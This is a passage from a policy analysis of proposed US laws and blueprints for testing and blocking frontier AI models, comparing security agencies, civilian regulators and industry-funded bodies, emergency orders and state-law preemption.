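If the penalties are too small, a company can treat the law as optional. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might pay that for a few weeks to beat a rival to market, but it would find a court order much harder to ignore.

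A federal duty to give the NSA access wouldn't by itself conflict with the frontier AI laws in California, New York or Illinois, since a developer can publish a safety plan and also submit to a federal test. The state laws would probably survive unless Congress overrode them.

Developers could more easily challenge decisions made under a mandatory law, because those decisions would have legal consequences. But Congress could remove that advantage by exempting the reviews from the usual procedures, as it did with export controls. A mandatory security law with that exemption might protect companies less than an ordinary regulation with the same duties.

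Senate negotiators wanted a different bargain that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This was a large change for Cruz, who had led the push for the 2025 moratorium. In June, House Science Committee Republicans (2026) had drafted the least demanding proposal, a bill that would write voluntary testing agreements into law without making the tests mandatory.

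### Emergency orders with a 72-hour limit

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives the most detailed account of what would happen after a bad test result. Its rules would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The rules have no revenue threshold, so a heavily funded start-up with no customers could be covered.

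Each developer would publish a safety framework, as the state laws already require, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for its contents. The framework would have to deal with five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations
- loss of control and other dangers from autonomous models

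Federal examiners would go further than the Illinois audit, checking both whether the developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private verifiers might later help with the first check, but never the second.

If the standards missed an imminent danger, named senior officials could order a developer to halt development, stop using a model internally or recall it. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

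This would have given Commerce until 5:21 p.m. on Monday to go to court over the June order against Anthropic, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Instead, the license requirement for Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and the government published very little of its evidence. The government might still have won an extension, perhaps by showing the judge classified material, but it would have had to persuade someone outside the administration.

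Another provision gives the regulator more power than the 72-hour limit suggests. Developers' frameworks would have to include conditions for stopping work. In ARI's example, a developer should halt further development or deployment until any dispute over a safeguard's adequacy ends. An examiner who doubted a safeguard could then stop a project without an emergency order or a court, and with no deadline for ending the halt. ARI presents this as a way to reduce friction. A developer with a model waiting to launch would probably see it as the strongest power in the plan, and the 72-hour limit would do little to protect that developer.

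The blueprint would have applied to the Hugging Face breach better than a pre-release review, because it counts internal use as deployment. It would also require developers to report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, with measures such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work, and to report major changes within four business days. ARI was still pushing for such disclosure in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). In late November, Gottheimer and Moran introduced the RSI Safety Act on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems help build better ones (Targeted News Service).

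States could still pass stricter laws. Complying with a federal duty would count as complying with a state one only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. The whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Fixing the order, or borrowing from nuclear safety

Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes improving the June order without replacing it. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She would have the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centers as outside assessors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE. These centers already have secure facilities and qualified staff, and they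 don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

The centers depend on the government, however. A laboratory with a long-standing Pentagon contract may hesitate to tell a Pentagon agency that its test is flawed. Such a laboratory would still be better than no check, and its specialists could find technical errors even if they were reluctant to challenge policy.

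Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. This would cost little and would address the worry that officials might choose partners as a favor. A regional bank could see how to qualify, and if it met the criteria but was left out, it could ask why. But neither change would make a developer submit a model, so Gottheimer's objection to the order would remain.

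An unsigned paper from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), goes much further. It borrows methods from nuclear safety, laboratories that handle pathogens, and weapons procurement. Federal agencies would publish a hazard scale for AI within six months, based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Developers of more dangerous models would need stronger safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models. Companies selling AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could be liable for harm if they knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings.

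A hazard scale is appealing because the field can't yet agree on how serious a jailbreak is, but a model is harder to classify than a nuclear facility. Inspectors can measure how much radioactive material a facility holds, and that amount doesn't change when someone finds a new way to misuse it. A model's rating might rise overnight because a researcher discovered a jailbreak or a customer connected it to better tools. Six months is enough time to publish a first scale, but probably not to find out whether it works.

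The paper says examiners would focus on national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions. But the hazard scale includes loss of control, and examiners investigating that would have to look at how a company trains, tests and uses its models, which are among its most important business decisions. The paper also doesn't say whether examiners could block a release or what would happen to state law, so the two biggest disputes would remain open.

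Its comparisons do help with the argument over whether security requirements are regulation, since federal controls on nuclear material and the most dangerous pathogens are plainly both.

### Who should do the testing

The proposals rely on three kinds of institution, a security agency, a civilian regulator and an industry-funded body like the one that oversees stockbrokers.

| | Security agency | Civilian regulator | Industry-funded body |
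|---|---|---|---|
| Closest proposal | American AI Security Act | ARI's blueprint | Hassabis's plan |
| Who sets the standards | The NSA, if the law follows the June order | A federal regulator, with technical advice from CAISI | The body, under federal supervision |
| Who can read them | Cleared officials, and developers as far as the NSA allows | Anyone | Anyone, if it copies the stockbrokers' regulator |
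| Who pays | Taxpayers | Mostly taxpayers; developers would pay for any private verifiers | AI companies |
| Who hears appeals | Nobody, under the June order | A court, for emergency orders | For stockbrokers, the SEC and then a court |

The NSA is the natural choice for judging cyberattacks. It knows how foreign hackers work and can compare a model's abilities with theirs without revealing what it knows. It is less suited to assessing biological and radiological weapons, which the American AI Security Act would also have it do, because the government's expertise in those is mostly in the health agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories. The NSA's main weakness is secrecy. If officials can't explain why they stopped a model, the company won't know what to fix, and the public won't know whether they acted on a real danger or a grudge.

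A civilian regulator can publish its standards, so a developer knows what to aim for before spending heavily on training. But it is easier for a president to pressure, as the White House's reported requests to CAISI suggest. ARI would write the kinds of risk into the statute and forbid the regulator to lower a standard once it is set. This would prevent a later administration from weakening the standards, but the first administration could still set very low ones. It could also understaff the agency without changing the standards.

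An industry-funded body could pay salaries closer to what AI companies pay, and buy the computing power it needs without waiting for Congress. But its members would be funding their own supervision, and might press for standards that they already meet and newcomers don't. ARI's blueprint tries to raise the money without giving companies that influence. Private verifiers would have no say in the rules and wouldn't form what ARI calls a "self-regulating guild." Developers' fees would go through a government-controlled fund, no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and examiners would rotate between companies. The unsigned November framework doesn't include rotation, although its examiners would work inside the companies and might adopt their hosts' views.

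The civilian design looks best, mainly because it can combine the strengths of the others. A civilian regulator can ask the NSA to run a classified hacking test and still publish the standard of proof it will apply to the result. It can charge developers fees without letting them write the rules. Making an intelligence agency open, or a body funded by its members independent, is much harder. Political pressure would still be a serious problem, which is why the right to go to court matters so much in ARI's plan.

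### Does the word "security" win companies over?

There is little direct evidence of how companies see these bills. Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, praised a separate bill by Gottheimer and Lawler on standards for AI agents, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*. The company welcomed continuous monitoring and identity checks. Cybersecurity companies sell such services, so its support is weak evidence of what the developers who would have to comply think. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* includes an endorsement of the AI Kill Switch Act on the commercial grounds that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers their competitors can't.

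Developers' reactions to similar powers are more informative. OpenAI accepted federal security tests while opposing SB 1047, so the security label, or the involvement of a federal agency, may have made testing more acceptable to it. But neither made OpenAI comfortable with the limits on GPT-5.6.

By September, Chris Lehane had written that OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities," as LaCasse reported. He used the older term "safety" and evidently didn't think he had to call the requirements "security" to make them acceptable.

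Anthropic supports a power to block dangerous models but objected to the evidence and procedure behind the export order. ARI's emergency orders would address much of that complaint, while a secret NSA veto would add to it. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg, however, helped delay even a voluntary security review. Andreessen Horowitz's argument against regulating developers applies equally to security rules.

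So the industry has no single objection to blocking powers, and calling them security requirements changes few minds. Overriding state law seems to win more support, judging by OpenAI's welcome for the Great American AI Act draft. On that evidence, OpenAI would be more likely to support the Senate's combination of blocking power and preemption than ARI's blueprint. Trade groups that have campaigned for one national rulebook have the same reason to prefer the Senate's version. Anthropic would look first at how strong the federal rules were.

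This evidence can't isolate the effect of the word "security," because the models were becoming much more capable while the companies changed their positions. OpenAI might have asked for mandatory rules in 2026 whatever they were called.

### The powers a new law would leave in place

Trump is a larger obstacle than the companies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in mid-September Congress was still far from agreement and Trump still opposed regulation. Some Republicans were less opposed. Senator Todd Young of Indiana pressed the White House for more oversight, warning that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026). Trump's later comments about accepting guardrails leave some room for a narrow bill, especially one about cyberattacks.

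But even a good law would only add to the government's powers unless Congress also limited the existing ones. ARI wants its blueprint to replace "ad hoc intervention," but it doesn't propose restricting the export controls that Commerce used in June. An official who expected to lose in court after 72 hours could instead send another export letter, with no court deadline and no published standard. Congress could prevent this by making the new law the only way to block a model's domestic release on security grounds, while keeping export controls for actual transfers of model weights abroad. Without such a clause, the government could still use export controls to block a model that had passed every test the new law required.
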